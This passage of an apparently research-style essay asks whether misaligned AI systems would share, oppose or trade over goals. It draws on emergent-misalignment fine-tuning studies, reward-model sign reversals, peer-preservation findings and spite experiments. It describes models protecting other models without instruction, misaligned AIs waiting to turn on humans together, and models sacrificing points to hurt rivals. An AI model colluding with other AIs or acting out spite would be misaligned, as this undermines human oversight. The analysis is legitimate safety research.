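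They focused on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words. To find each head's contribution, they copied its output from a misaligned version into the original model and measured how far this moved the original towards the misaligned direction. They did this for 368 heads in each version and listed the five that contributed most.

Three heads appeared on all three lists. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing on all three would be about one in a thousand. But the three versions started from identical weights, so we should expect some overlap.

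The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unaltered | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, but they don't account for everything, especially in the medical version. The other two heads on each list were different for every version. Across all 368 heads, the correlation between two versions' rankings was between 0.46 and 0.60, so the rankings varied a good deal further down the lists.

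The three heads that the versions shared did similar work, but they were not fully interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved these heads' outputs from the medical version into the financial one, they recovered only 59% of the effect of the financial version's own heads. Moving them from the sports version into the medical one produced 119% of the original effect.

The experiment with replaced heads used only nine questions. The head rankings and the swaps relied on sample answers from only the medical version, which may have made some heads look more important than they are.

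### How far do these results extend?

Each of these two studies used one base model, and the two models belong to the same family. Both studies also used the same three types of bad advice. They therefore provide evidence about how similar two fine-tunes of one model would be, but no direct evidence about how similar an AI from OpenAI and one from Anthropic would be.

The results for fine-tunes of one model count somewhat against Shah's expectation that different fine-tuning data would produce different kinds of misalignment. But the faults tested were all forms of recklessness, whether medical, financial or sporting, so faults with less in common, such as cruelty and laziness, would test his view better.

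Whether the results extend to other companies' models depends on where the reckless pattern came from. Nadaf found it in a model that the developer had already fine-tuned, so it could have come from either pretraining or that fine-tuning. If it came from pretraining on human text, other companies' models could well have an equivalent. Researchers might have to look for it in a different place, because two networks trained from scratch may store the same concept in different positions.

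A more basic problem is that models can share a style of bad behaviour without sharing a final goal. The judge's score records that an answer was unacceptable, and the shared direction distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Neither measures what the model would want to do with a region of space or whether it would care what another AI did there. Misaligned models have also named quite different aims when researchers asked them.

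### Loyalty to other AIs

Two AIs with otherwise unrelated goals would have something in common if each cared about AIs as a group. Carlsmith considers AIs that want other AIs to gain power simply because they are AIs, whatever those AIs would do with it. He doubts this goal is likely.

His reason is that one of the best arguments for expecting AIs to plot against humans doesn't apply to it. On the usual account, plotting would help an AI achieve many different ambitious, long-term goals, so we don't need to know which one it has. Loyalty to AIs as a group is a single, quite specific goal, so we would need a particular reason to expect training to produce it.

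Carlsmith mentions that AIs might form tribes on the basis of very broad similarities, as humans often do, or adopt a moral outlook in which the liberation of AIs is good in itself. But he thinks this reasoning is quite speculative and risks treating AIs as if they were people, unless someone can explain why what made humans tribal would also affect AIs.

Some evidence now counts against this doubt. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models from several companies sometimes acted to protect other models without being instructed to. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. Many models in that study also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves would be copied.

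Carlsmith asked why anyone should take this hypothesis seriously, and behaviour of this kind is a reason to do so. But it can be explained without loyalty to a group. A model might protect another model out of a general kindness that it would also show to a human colleague or a dog. It might be acting out a familiar story about machines that stand together, just as Claude Opus 4 completed a sentence about its secret goal with paperclips. The figures for GPT-4o come from the kind of trade-off that Trhlik and colleagues found to change with the task. A model could also want similar AIs to be copied without wanting every AI to succeed.

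Carlsmith finds it less speculative that AIs will have similar values by default than that they will act out of solidarity, and he considers similar values one of the most worrying possibilities. The evidence from present models also supports similar preferences much better than it supports solidarity. An AI that helped another because they wanted the same things would have no reason to continue if the other's goals changed, whereas one that helped out of solidarity would go on helping.

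## How can goals built from the same concepts oppose each other?

Two AIs could both learn from human text what wilderness is and why people care about it, and yet one could come to want more of it and the other less. According to the argument from shared concepts, conflicts like this could be fairly common among misaligned AIs:

1. AIs get the concepts in their goals from training data, and much of that data is human text that many AIs share.
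2. Human text supplies a limited number of things to care about, such as safety, status, freedom and suffering.
3. So two misaligned AIs' goals will often concern the same thing.
4. A goal has a direction as well as a topic. An AI can want more of a thing or less of it, or want it treated in one way and not another.
5. So two misaligned AIs may want the same outcome, or one may want what the other is trying to prevent. Ample matter and energy for both would not end the second kind of conflict.

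An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives a human example of the fourth step. Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades people to care about animals, hoping they will protect nature. One of these people, Briana, notices how much animals suffer in the wild, concludes that there should be less wilderness, and campaigns to reduce it, which horrifies Anthony. He would not have objected if she had taken up an unrelated interest such as stamp collecting instead.

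### Do AIs' goals use the same few concepts?

Misaligned models seem to draw on what they learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open-weight models on bad examples strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. By adjusting single features, the researchers could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

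However, fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. So human text may give a model the concept of a manipulator, while the form of later training affects whether the model becomes more like one. This roughly supports the argument, since two AIs could have the same concept but move in different directions.

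It is harder to say how many of these concepts there are. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), close together and values that tend to conflict, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for this circle inside language models. They found a direction for each value by taking a model's average internal activity during answers that expressed the value and subtracting the average during answers that didn't. They did this with and without instructions to prioritise the value, then kept what the two directions had in common. In a small open model, two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the ten values, whereas ten unrelated directions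 would give about 22%. In a separate test of its behaviour, the model sought power more when pushed in the "power" direction and less when pushed towards "benevolence".

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found a looser version of the circle using 20 narrower values. With the best method, similarities between values correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.51 in a pretrained model and 0.33 in its instruction-tuned version. Methods that matched the circle better also had more predictable side effects, in that pushing a model towards one value tended to favour compatible values over opposing ones.

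These results may exaggerate how opposed the values are. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions before comparing them, and the method that Han and colleagues used to find their two dimensions also measures from the average. The directions left after this subtraction must add up to zero, so some must point against others even if all the original directions were similar. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports that a model represented security and self-direction similarly, although Schwartz's theory treats them as opposites.

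Researchers also choose the number of values in advance. *Do LLMs Have Values?* used five language models to decide which of Schwartz's ten values each survey question was about. For a question about how important friends are in people's lives, all five models' answers included stimulation and conformity. That seems an odd way to describe what people get from their friends, and any list of ten values will probably lose a lot of detail.

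Even if values fit a circle perfectly, that would not show that those on opposite sides are directly opposed. Achievement and benevolence conflict in a human life partly because they compete for the same time, which is more like rivalry over resources. An AI that wanted achievement would have no reason to object to a sealed-off region full of kind people. Conformity and self-direction are more likely to be directly opposed, since an AI that valued independence might well prefer a region of bare rock to one full of obedient minds.

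### How often would random goals agree or conflict?

With thousands of features, random goals are nearly always close to indifferent to each other. But if each AI gives a random weight to each of only five shared concepts, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The probability density of a similarity *c* is then proportional to 1 − *c*², so about 16% of pairs fall below −0.5 and the same share fall above 0.5.

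| Shared concepts | Standard deviation of similarity | Pairs below −0.5 | Pairs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | Almost none | Almost none |

So the share of strongly opposed pairs could range from a third, if we describe human values with two dimensions, to 1%, if we use twenty. The evidence about models' internal directions doesn't show which number of dimensions is right.

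Narrow goals give a similar result. If each AI cares about just one of five concepts, chosen at random, and is as likely to want less of it as more, a tenth of pairs have identical goals and a tenth have exactly opposite ones. The other four fifths are indifferent to each other's goals and would conflict only over resources.

All these figures assume that an AI is as likely to want less of something as more of it, which is surely wrong for health or suffering. Suppose instead that each AI's list of weights is the sum of two parts: a common lean of length *m*, which is the same for every AI, and an individual part with an average squared length of *s*², which points in a random direction. When we multiply two AIs' lists together and add up the products, everything involving the individual parts averages out to zero, which leaves *m*². The average squared length of each list is *m*² + *s*².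 The expected similarity is therefore about

*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

If the two parts are equally large, this is 0.5. If the lean is twice as long as the individual part, it is 0.8.

A lean makes strong opposition much rarer. With five concepts and two equally large parts, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of goals would have a similarity below −0.5, compared with about one in six without a lean.

AIs with broadly similar goals can still be opposed on particular points. Suppose that two AIs have an overall similarity of 0.5, that the lean favours all five concepts equally, and that the individual variation in each weight follows a bell curve. Each weight then has a 16% chance of being negative. The two AIs would have opposite signs on any given concept 27% of the time, and 79% of such pairs would have opposite signs on at least one of the five. Many of those disagreements would involve small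 weights and might never matter, but others could give the AIs something to fight about besides resources.

### What would the opposition be about?

The simplest kind of opposition is over whether something should exist. Some misaligned models have talked about destroying all digital records. An AI that really had this goal would be opposed to one that wanted to record everything that happened. The first AI would object to the second's archives even in a region it could never use itself.

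Two agents can also care about the same object but want incompatible things for it. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce wild animal suffering even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of controlling the first artificial general intelligence and shaping the future as it likes. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

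The ecologists and the welfarists might both do better with a compromise. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species, or about big, majestic animals, than about the number of termites. The welfarists could get rid of 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones that the ecologists would miss least. They could also keep some of everything and add lifelike robot animals that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60, which is better than an even chance of getting 100, worth 50 on average.

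Opponents can gain this much from a deal because their goals are not exact opposites. The ecologists don't want animals to suffer, and the welfarists don't mind biodiversity. Tomasik expects such deals to be possible whenever two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites".

A simple geometric model shows the same point. Suppose the winner of a contest can change the world by a fixed distance in any direction. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets cos θ, where θ is the angle between their goals and cos θ is the goals' similarity. An even contest is therefore worth (1 + cos θ)/2 to each. If they instead agree to move the world in the direction halfway between their goals, each gets cos(θ/2), which is the square root of that amount. With a similarity of −0.5, the contest is worth 0.25 to each and the compromise 0.5. With a similarity of −0.9, the contest is worth 0.05 and the compromise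 0.22. When the goals differ, both sides gain from compromise unless the similarity is exactly −1.

This assumes a halfway outcome exists, which is not always true. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of two people who both care about spiritual worship but have different gods. Both believe that nobody can worship two gods at once, so they may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

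Two AIs with goals like these might still be indifferent to each other's work. If each considered the other's temples a waste of stone, they would compete only for the stone. But if each considered the other's temples idolatry, their goals would be directly opposed, because each would prefer bare rock to those temples.

A small difference in how two AIs understand a concept can also make them opposed. The essay on Reducing Suffering imagines an AI that humans ask to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe mental illnesses. Another AI that described its goal in the same words, but had a better idea of what happiness was, would see most of this work as a disaster.

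### Can agreement break down as AIs become more powerful?

Two agents with different goals can agree about nearly everything in the present world and still want very different futures. Forethought compares two theories of what makes a life good. Hedonists think it is pleasure, while preference-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what you want. Both favour curing diseases, because healthy people usually have more pleasure and get more of what they want.

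This agreement may not last once there are no more diseases to cure. With very advanced technology, a hedonist could create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences to satisfy. As each side gets better at producing exactly what it values, the result may become worthless to the other side, or even bad. In the long run, the two goals are indifferent to each other if the preference theorist sees the blissful beings as merely worthless, and opposed if the preference theorist sees a mind with so few preferences as a tragedy.

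Forethought compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. After 10 metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Studies of how models rank ordinary outcomes mostly test cases where slightly different goals would still produce similar rankings.

The argument from shared concepts also has a more basic problem. Forethought points out that two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, and still disagree about what a very good future would look like. To agree, they would need the same views on which experiences are best and which kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective facts about this, Forethought sees little reason for them to choose the same answers from the vast range of possible ones.

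In the earlier calculation's terms, "pleasure" is a single concept when two AIs are choosing between a holiday and a toothache, but it could be a billion features when they are choosing which of a billion possible kinds of mind to fill a galaxy with. An AI that tried to get the most out of every atom might care about one of these kinds and treat nearly all the others as worthless. Strong optimisation could therefore restore the conditions for indifference that the argument from random goals relies on, even for AIs whose goals began with the same human word.

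This problem is most serious for AIs that want as much of something as possible. An AI that only wanted people to be reasonably happy would accept many kinds of happy mind, so its goal would stay close to the ordinary concept.

### Does human data agree about what is good?

The main objection to expecting opposition is that people mostly agree, in what they write, about what is good and bad. They disagree about how much freedom to give up for security, but few think that health is bad or that children should suffer. If that is right, AIs that learn from human text should strongly tend to want the same things and disagree mostly about how much weight to give each.

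Some evidence from present models supports this. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) gave three small models from different companies a survey about Schwartz's ten values. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models rated most of the values fairly high, including some that the theory treats as opposites. Fine-tuning the models to give a value less weight changed their behaviour more than fine-tuning them to give it more, perhaps because the ratings had little room to rise.

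But human text also records deep disputes. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' views on 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, with the views of more than 30 politicians and parties, using a language model to simulate the politicians' answers. The most important difference among these views was a clear division between left and right. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty and someone who wants to expand it are not competing for resources, and neither would be satisfied if the other's policy applied only somewhere else.

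But most of the models, unlike the politicians, clustered together on the left, even though their training data presumably included plenty of arguments from both sides. So a dispute in the training data doesn't necessarily become a dispute between AIs, because other parts of training can push them all in one direction. This result is probably the best evidence that AIs lean the same way on questions where humans disagree.

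However, the lean might not survive misalignment. Few texts praise suffering, but many describe people who enjoy causing it. If the persona selection model is right, bad fine-tuning can push a model towards such characters. Human text can therefore teach an AI both that cruelty is bad and how to act like someone who thinks it is good.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that such fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. An AI damaged in this way might have confused goals that don't consistently favor or oppose any concept. Another AI could find it dangerous and hard to predict without being consistently opposed to it.

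### Can an error in training reverse a goal?

An AI that wants the opposite of what its developers intended may be closer to the intended AI than one that wants paperclips is. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky points out that if an AI contained an exact description *V* of everything humans value, a small change would turn it into an AI that maximised −*V*. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets −34. If an AI's goal didn't mention human values, flipping a single sign wouldn't make it maximise −*V*.

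In 2019 a bug reversed a model's goal. Researchers at OpenAI were using human ratings to train GPT‑2, an early language model, to write pleasant text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a second term, so the language stayed natural. The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and only noticed when it had finished.

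The result was so bad because the ratings contained accurate information about what people disliked. If the ratings had been random, flipping their sign would have made no difference. Anyone who read the model's output could see that something had gone wrong, and a company is unlikely to release a model with such an obvious fault. A reversal that affected only a few unusual situations, or appeared only after release, would therefore be a more realistic danger.

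Narrower reversals can come from bad data. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. Before fine-tuning, the models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. Afterwards, on test pairs from seven other fields, including law, sport and home safety, one model preferred the harmful answer 86% of the time if it had trained on medicine and 97% of the time if it had trained on finance.

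Before fine-tuning, the angle between the model's representations of sound and harmful answers was about 28°. Fine-tuning reduced it to less than 4°. The same thing happened in a control model that learned only to prefer polite answers, but that model still preferred the harmful answer in fewer than 10% of pairs. In the models trained on harmful advice, a further small rotation reversed the preference by making the harmful answers score slightly higher. The angles between each kind of answer and the direction that determines the score ultimately differed by only about 1° to 1.4°.

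However, the training reversed only some of the model's preferences. When Puri and Prakash used broader questions, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world, the model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after training on medicine and 37% after training on finance. It had apparently learned to prefer bad advice rather than harm in general. Language models trained on the same data changed much less than the reward models did. The researchers didn't test whether a language model would become misaligned if it were trained using one of the reversed reward models.

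Good pretraining doesn't seem to stop later fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pretraining, including one that had seen extra material intended to make it better behaved. That model gave fewer misaligned answers at first, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A tendency that models share from pretraining may therefore be fairly easy to overturn.

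Yudkowsky thinks a complete reversal of human values is a narrow target, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone without trying to create anything worse than death. Opposition between two AIs is a wider target, because it requires only one reversed sign on something the other AI cares about. For example, if two AIs give equal weight to the same five concepts, but one of them has a single sign reversed, their goals still have a similarity of 0.6, but they want opposite things on that concept.

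A reversal makes two AIs opposed only if it affects just one of them. Suppose that each AI's attitude to some concept has a 10% chance of being reversed, independently of the other's. The two AIs would then be opposed on that concept 18% of the time. Both would have it reversed 1% of the time, and they would then agree. If the reversals have a common cause, such as a faulty dataset that two companies both bought, agreement becomes more likely and opposition less likely. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice undergo similar internal changes, which suggests that this could happen. Two AIs that had both learned to prefer harm might oppose nearly everything humans wanted but very little of what the other AI wanted.

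## When does wanting the same thing make two AIs rivals?

Two AIs with the same goal could be opposed if the goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. For example, if both had learned to want their rivals harmed, each might want the other harmed, since each could be one of the other's rivals. They would agree if both had learned to want humans harmed, because that goal describes the same outcome whichever AI holds it.

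Replacing words like "my" with a name shows whether two AIs, A and B, want the same thing. "Paperclips should exist" has no such word, so if both want this, they are allies. "My reward should be high" becomes "A's reward should be high" for A and "B's reward should be high" for B. How much these two goals conflict depends largely on whether both can be achieved.

| Each AI wants | Can both have it? | How each sees the other's success | Source of any clash |
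|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips to exist | Yes | Good | None in the goals |
| A high reward of its own | Usually | Neither good nor bad | Resource rivalry |
| Its own survival | Often | Neither good nor bad | Resource rivalry, or fear of attack |
| Profits for its own developer | Often | Neither good nor bad | Resource rivalry |
| Its own developer to lead the market | No | Bad | Direct opposition |
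| First place | No | Bad | Direct opposition |
| Sole control of everything | No | Bad | Direct opposition |

Reward is probably the easiest of these to share. In training, it is a number that the developer's computers assign, and giving one AI a high number takes nothing away from another. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* names some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that would take few resources to satisfy. An AI that wanted as many running copies of itself as possible would be harder to satisfy, because each copy needs chips that another AI's copies could use.

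Two AIs that each want to survive also compete if a developer has room for only one of them, but a second data centre would end the competition.

More data centres wouldn't help two AIs that each want to outscore the other. Write *x*ᴀ and *x*ʙ for their scores. Then

Uᴀ = *x*ᴀ − *x*ʙ and Uʙ = *x*ʙ − *x*ᴀ

If two AIs each want to maximize "my score minus the other's", they would describe their goals in the same words, but each one's utility function is the negative of the other's. They would be opposed even if both had ample resources and a permanently sealed border separated them.

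An AI might also care about its rival's score less than its own. Suppose that each AI's utility is its own score minus *k* times the other's. The cosine similarity between the two goals is then

−2*k* / (1 + *k*²)

This is 0 when *k* is 0, about −0.2 when *k* is 0.1, −0.8 when *k* is 0.5 and −1 when *k* is 1. So even a fairly mild interest in a rival's failure makes the goals strongly opposed by this measure. But as long as *k* is below 1, both AIs are better off if each gets an extra point.

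An AI may want rank or control only as a means to something else. It might want first place because its developer deletes the runners-up, or sole control because it wants to make paperclips undisturbed. Guaranteed survival would end the conflict in the first case, and a secure border would end it in the second. The last three rows of the table describe direct opposition only if the AIs want rank or control for its own sake.

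### Would identical AIs cooperate?

Hubinger argued that AIs would be similar to each other, and predicted that they would cooperate very easily because they would be built alike and might share nearly all of their weights. He therefore thought that disasters caused by AIs failing to coordinate or bargain were relatively unlikely.

Shah replied that this argument proves too much, since humans are also built much alike and still fail to coordinate and strike bargains. He added that even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them, as when each system wants resources for itself. He expected AIs to have such preferences, and he doubted that they would be far more alike than humans are.

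Hubinger accepted the point about indexical preferences, at least for AIs aligned with human users who have such preferences themselves. For example, two copies of one model could work for the buyer and the seller of the same house. But he still expected AIs to be much more alike than humans are. He worried most about bargaining between misaligned AIs and humans with aligned AIs, but he thought this would never happen because the AIs would be either all aligned or all misaligned. He expected a much smaller risk from bargaining between different groups of humans and their aligned AIs.

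This reply has little bearing on two misaligned AIs that each want something for themselves. Elsewhere in the exchange, Hubinger assumed that misaligned AIs would share the same goals. He argued that they could all wait for the best moment to turn on humans, and that none of them would have much to fear from replacement because its successor would probably want similar things. That argument works if the goal is for paperclips to exist, but if the goal is "my survival", an AI about to be deleted gains nothing from a successor that also wants to survive.

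So Shah seems to be right that identical designs don't guarantee agreement. How often AIs with the same design would disagree depends on what a model means by "me". It could mean one running copy, the weights that all the copies share, or a whole family of models that includes later versions. If it means the weights, then a thousand copies that want "my survival" all want the same outcome, and deleting one copy does very little to set back the others' goal. If it means the running copy, the thousand copies each have a different goal. *Utility Engineering* found that many models moderately preferred outcomes in which similar AIs would be copied. This fits one of the broader meanings, but it's weak evidence because those models were only answering questions.

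### Conflict-prone preferences

Some goals concern other agents as well as the agent that holds them. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it intrinsically wants to frustrate what other agents want. Its targets might be everyone, members of one group, or anyone it thinks has wronged it.

A spiteful AI doesn't need any view about paperclips to be opposed to a paperclip maximiser. It would want fewer paperclips next to that neighbour and fewer staples next to a staple maximiser. Spite can therefore cause direct opposition between AIs whose goals otherwise have nothing to do with each other. (Two AIs with nothing but spite would have nothing to frustrate.)

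Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, counts spite among several conflict-prone preferences, which make fighting less bad by an agent's own standards. In the extreme, a spiteful agent would act as if its only aim were to minimise another's utility, and an unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it wants. Clifton thinks both extremes are "prima facie quite unlikely". He is more concerned about milder versions, and about a taste for risk, which would make an AI more willing to gamble on winning a fight.

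### When it pays to lose a point

Training could favour spite if developers keep the AIs that do best compared with others. Suppose that A has 10 points, B has 11, and either can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. If only A does this, it leads by 9 points to 8, so developers would keep A even though it has fewer points than before.

| Who attacks | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
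| Neither | 10 | 11 | B |
| Only A | 9 | 8 | A |
| Only B | 7 | 10 | B |
| Both | 6 | 7 | B |

An AI that wants as many points as possible should never attack, because attacking always lowers its score by a point. But if only first place counts, A can win by attacking, and B needs to attack in case A does. Both may well end up attacking, in which case each loses 4 points and B is still in first place.

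The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes this incentive in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score, undetected and without losing any themselves. Players rewarded for their points have no reason to do it, but players rewarded for their rank always do. He guesses that the problem is fairly small in the simple games that most existing tournaments use, because they offer no easy way to hurt an opponent, though more complex games might.

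Spite also becomes less useful when there are more competitors. Suppose a developer scores each AI by its lead over the average of the others. With one rival, an AI that gives up 1 point to reduce that rival's score by 3 increases its lead by 2. With two rivals, the same move lowers their average by only 1.5, so the lead grows by half a point. With three rivals the lead doesn't change, and with more it shrinks. However, Oesterheld notes that two leading contestants in a large tournament may still be in an all-or-nothing contest with each other if they can recognise each other.

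His solution is to split the contestants into two groups, have each contestant play only against members of the other group, and rank it only against members of its own. Contestants then never compete for a place with anyone they play, so hurting an opponent no longer helps them. Competition therefore rewards spite only if the AIs can affect the rivals that developers rank them against.

Clifton points to similar results in evolutionary game theory on how selection can favour spite and aggression towards outsiders. Even a developer who couldn't predict what an AI would end up wanting might be able to predict that ranking it against others in training would push it towards wanting them to fail. But an AI that learns to attack its rivals in such a contest may want to hurt them, to come first or simply to get its reward, and only the first is spite.

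### Threats and borrowed grudges

Spite can also benefit an AI because other AIs may give in to it more often if they know it will retaliate no matter how much that harms it. Training could therefore favour spiteful AIs. Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many games like chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, could create this pressure towards spite.

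They also describe how training could fail to correct excessive vengefulness. Suppose two AIs each learn to cooperate until the other betrays them once, and then never to cooperate again. If neither betrays the other during training, they never carry out the punishment, so training never penalises its harshness. An AI could then carry this policy into a world where betrayals and misunderstandings happen.

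Training on human data could also make AIs rivals. According to Macé and colleagues, few people want to harm others in general, but the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is everywhere. They cite a review which found that people deciding on revenge don't seem to think about deterrence, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. An AI trained on such behaviour might learn to treat retaliation as an end in itself. Clifton also warns that an AI could copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. For instance, human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that copied this mistake could treat another AI as an enemy even though their goals were indifferent to each other or partly aligned.

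These are plausible ways for spite to arise, but they don't show how common it would be. Macé and colleagues say they still need to learn how much ordinary AI training favours spite.

### Do present models give up points to hurt a rival?

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose how to award points to themselves and another model. In one version of the game, option A gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. A model that chose B gave up 1 point and left the other model with 5 fewer.

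Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, and Mistral Small 3.2 chose it reliably. Claude explained that B gave both models points, while giving Claude close to its own maximum and a modest advantage. The paper describes Mistral's choice of B as cooperative, but the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as maximising their advantage. We can't tell from the points alone whether a model wants to win, dislikes an unequal split or wants its rival to do badly.

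After its opponent made an aggressive move, Qwen-3-30B gave up 4 points to lower the opponent's score. Llama 4 Maverick shifted towards options that heavily penalised the other model, even when Llama lost points too.

But the instructions presented the game as an evaluation out of 100 points, and in later turns the model learned that it was ahead or behind. The researchers also made up the opponent's moves. Many people would play to win in such a game without wishing anyone harm. The experiment shows that some models will accept a loss to reduce a rival's score when the situation looks like a contest, which is a reason to be careful about putting them in contests. But it is only weak evidence that any of them has spite as a final goal.

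### Could competition give AIs the same goal?

Competition might also change AIs' goals. An agent usually has reason to keep its final goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser that came to prefer thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI should change its goal if other agents can at least partly observe the change and will treat the AI so much better that the change serves the old goal.

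In one of their examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly came to hate any share below 80% would probably get at least $80. If both agents did this, they would get nothing.

They then imagine a world in which many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, any AI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies, all of them have the same technology, and the AIs don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Each AI gives a share *p* of its utility function to whatever helps it influence other agents, and keeps the rest for its original goals. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, an AI that keeps more of its original goals than its neighbours will die. The surviving AIs therefore push *p* towards 1, and could end up with nearly the same utility function, optimised for survival.

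This would not by itself make them allies. If the function is "my survival", each AI wants a different outcome. The argument also assumes that resources are scarce, and nothing in it removes that scarcity. The AIs would be rivals for resources but not directly opposed, since an AI that wanted only to survive would not object to another one surviving safely somewhere else.

Competition could even weaken an existing agreement. Suppose that two AIs start out wanting only paperclips to exist, and each then transfers a share *p* of its weight to its own survival. The similarity between their goals becomes

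(1 − *p*)² / ((1 − *p*)² + *p*²)

The similarity falls from 1 to 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, and to about 0.01 when *p* is 0.9. If one of the AIs had originally wanted fewer paperclips, the similarity would rise from −1 to about −0.01. In this simple model, competition moves both allies and enemies towards indifference.

The result would be different if the goals that help an AI survive included real concern for others. Miller and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, you would choose the ally who cared most about treating allies well. AIs that competed to be attractive partners might come to want each other to do well. A visible desire for revenge, which would be a conditional form of spite, might also protect an AI from blackmail.

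The AIs might not all end up with the same goal. Miller and colleagues consider a world with Aggressive and Passive utility functions, where an Aggressive AI does best against a Passive one but two Aggressive AIs waste resources on fighting. Suppose they meet in pairs to contest a prize worth 10. An Aggressive AI gets the whole prize when it meets a Passive one, two Passive AIs get 5 each, and two Aggressive AIs lose 5 each. The two types do equally well when half of the AIs are Aggressive, so neither drives out the other. If they meet at random, a quarter of their meetings are then fights.

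The AIs could also escape the pressure by agreeing on a maximum for *p*, although each would be tempted to cheat in ways that only a useful neighbour could see. The full argument requires extreme competition and AIs that can show each other what they want, so it is best read as a description of where strong pressure could lead, not a prediction of what the first misaligned AIs will be like.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a related argument that doesn't require AIs to rewrite their own goals. Natural selection can operate on anything that varies, competes and gets copied, and companies and armed forces will copy the AIs that work best. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and spread. He expects selection to make AIs more selfish over many generations, though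 he allows that unprecedented coordination could stop this.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI's own information to spread, whether or not the AI intends it. This is different from spite. In one of his examples, male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers then become ready to mate sooner. The lions gain from the killing and needn't care about the cubs. He is mainly concerned with how AIs would treat humans, but the same selection could also make copies of one model helpful to each other and hostile to other companies' models, since helping a copy spreads the same information.

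### Loyalty to different developers

Two copies of one model that want "my developer's success" are allies, because the phrase refers to the same company for both. Models from two companies that each had this goal would want different companies to succeed. They could both get what they wanted if success meant making a profit, but not if it meant beating everyone else.

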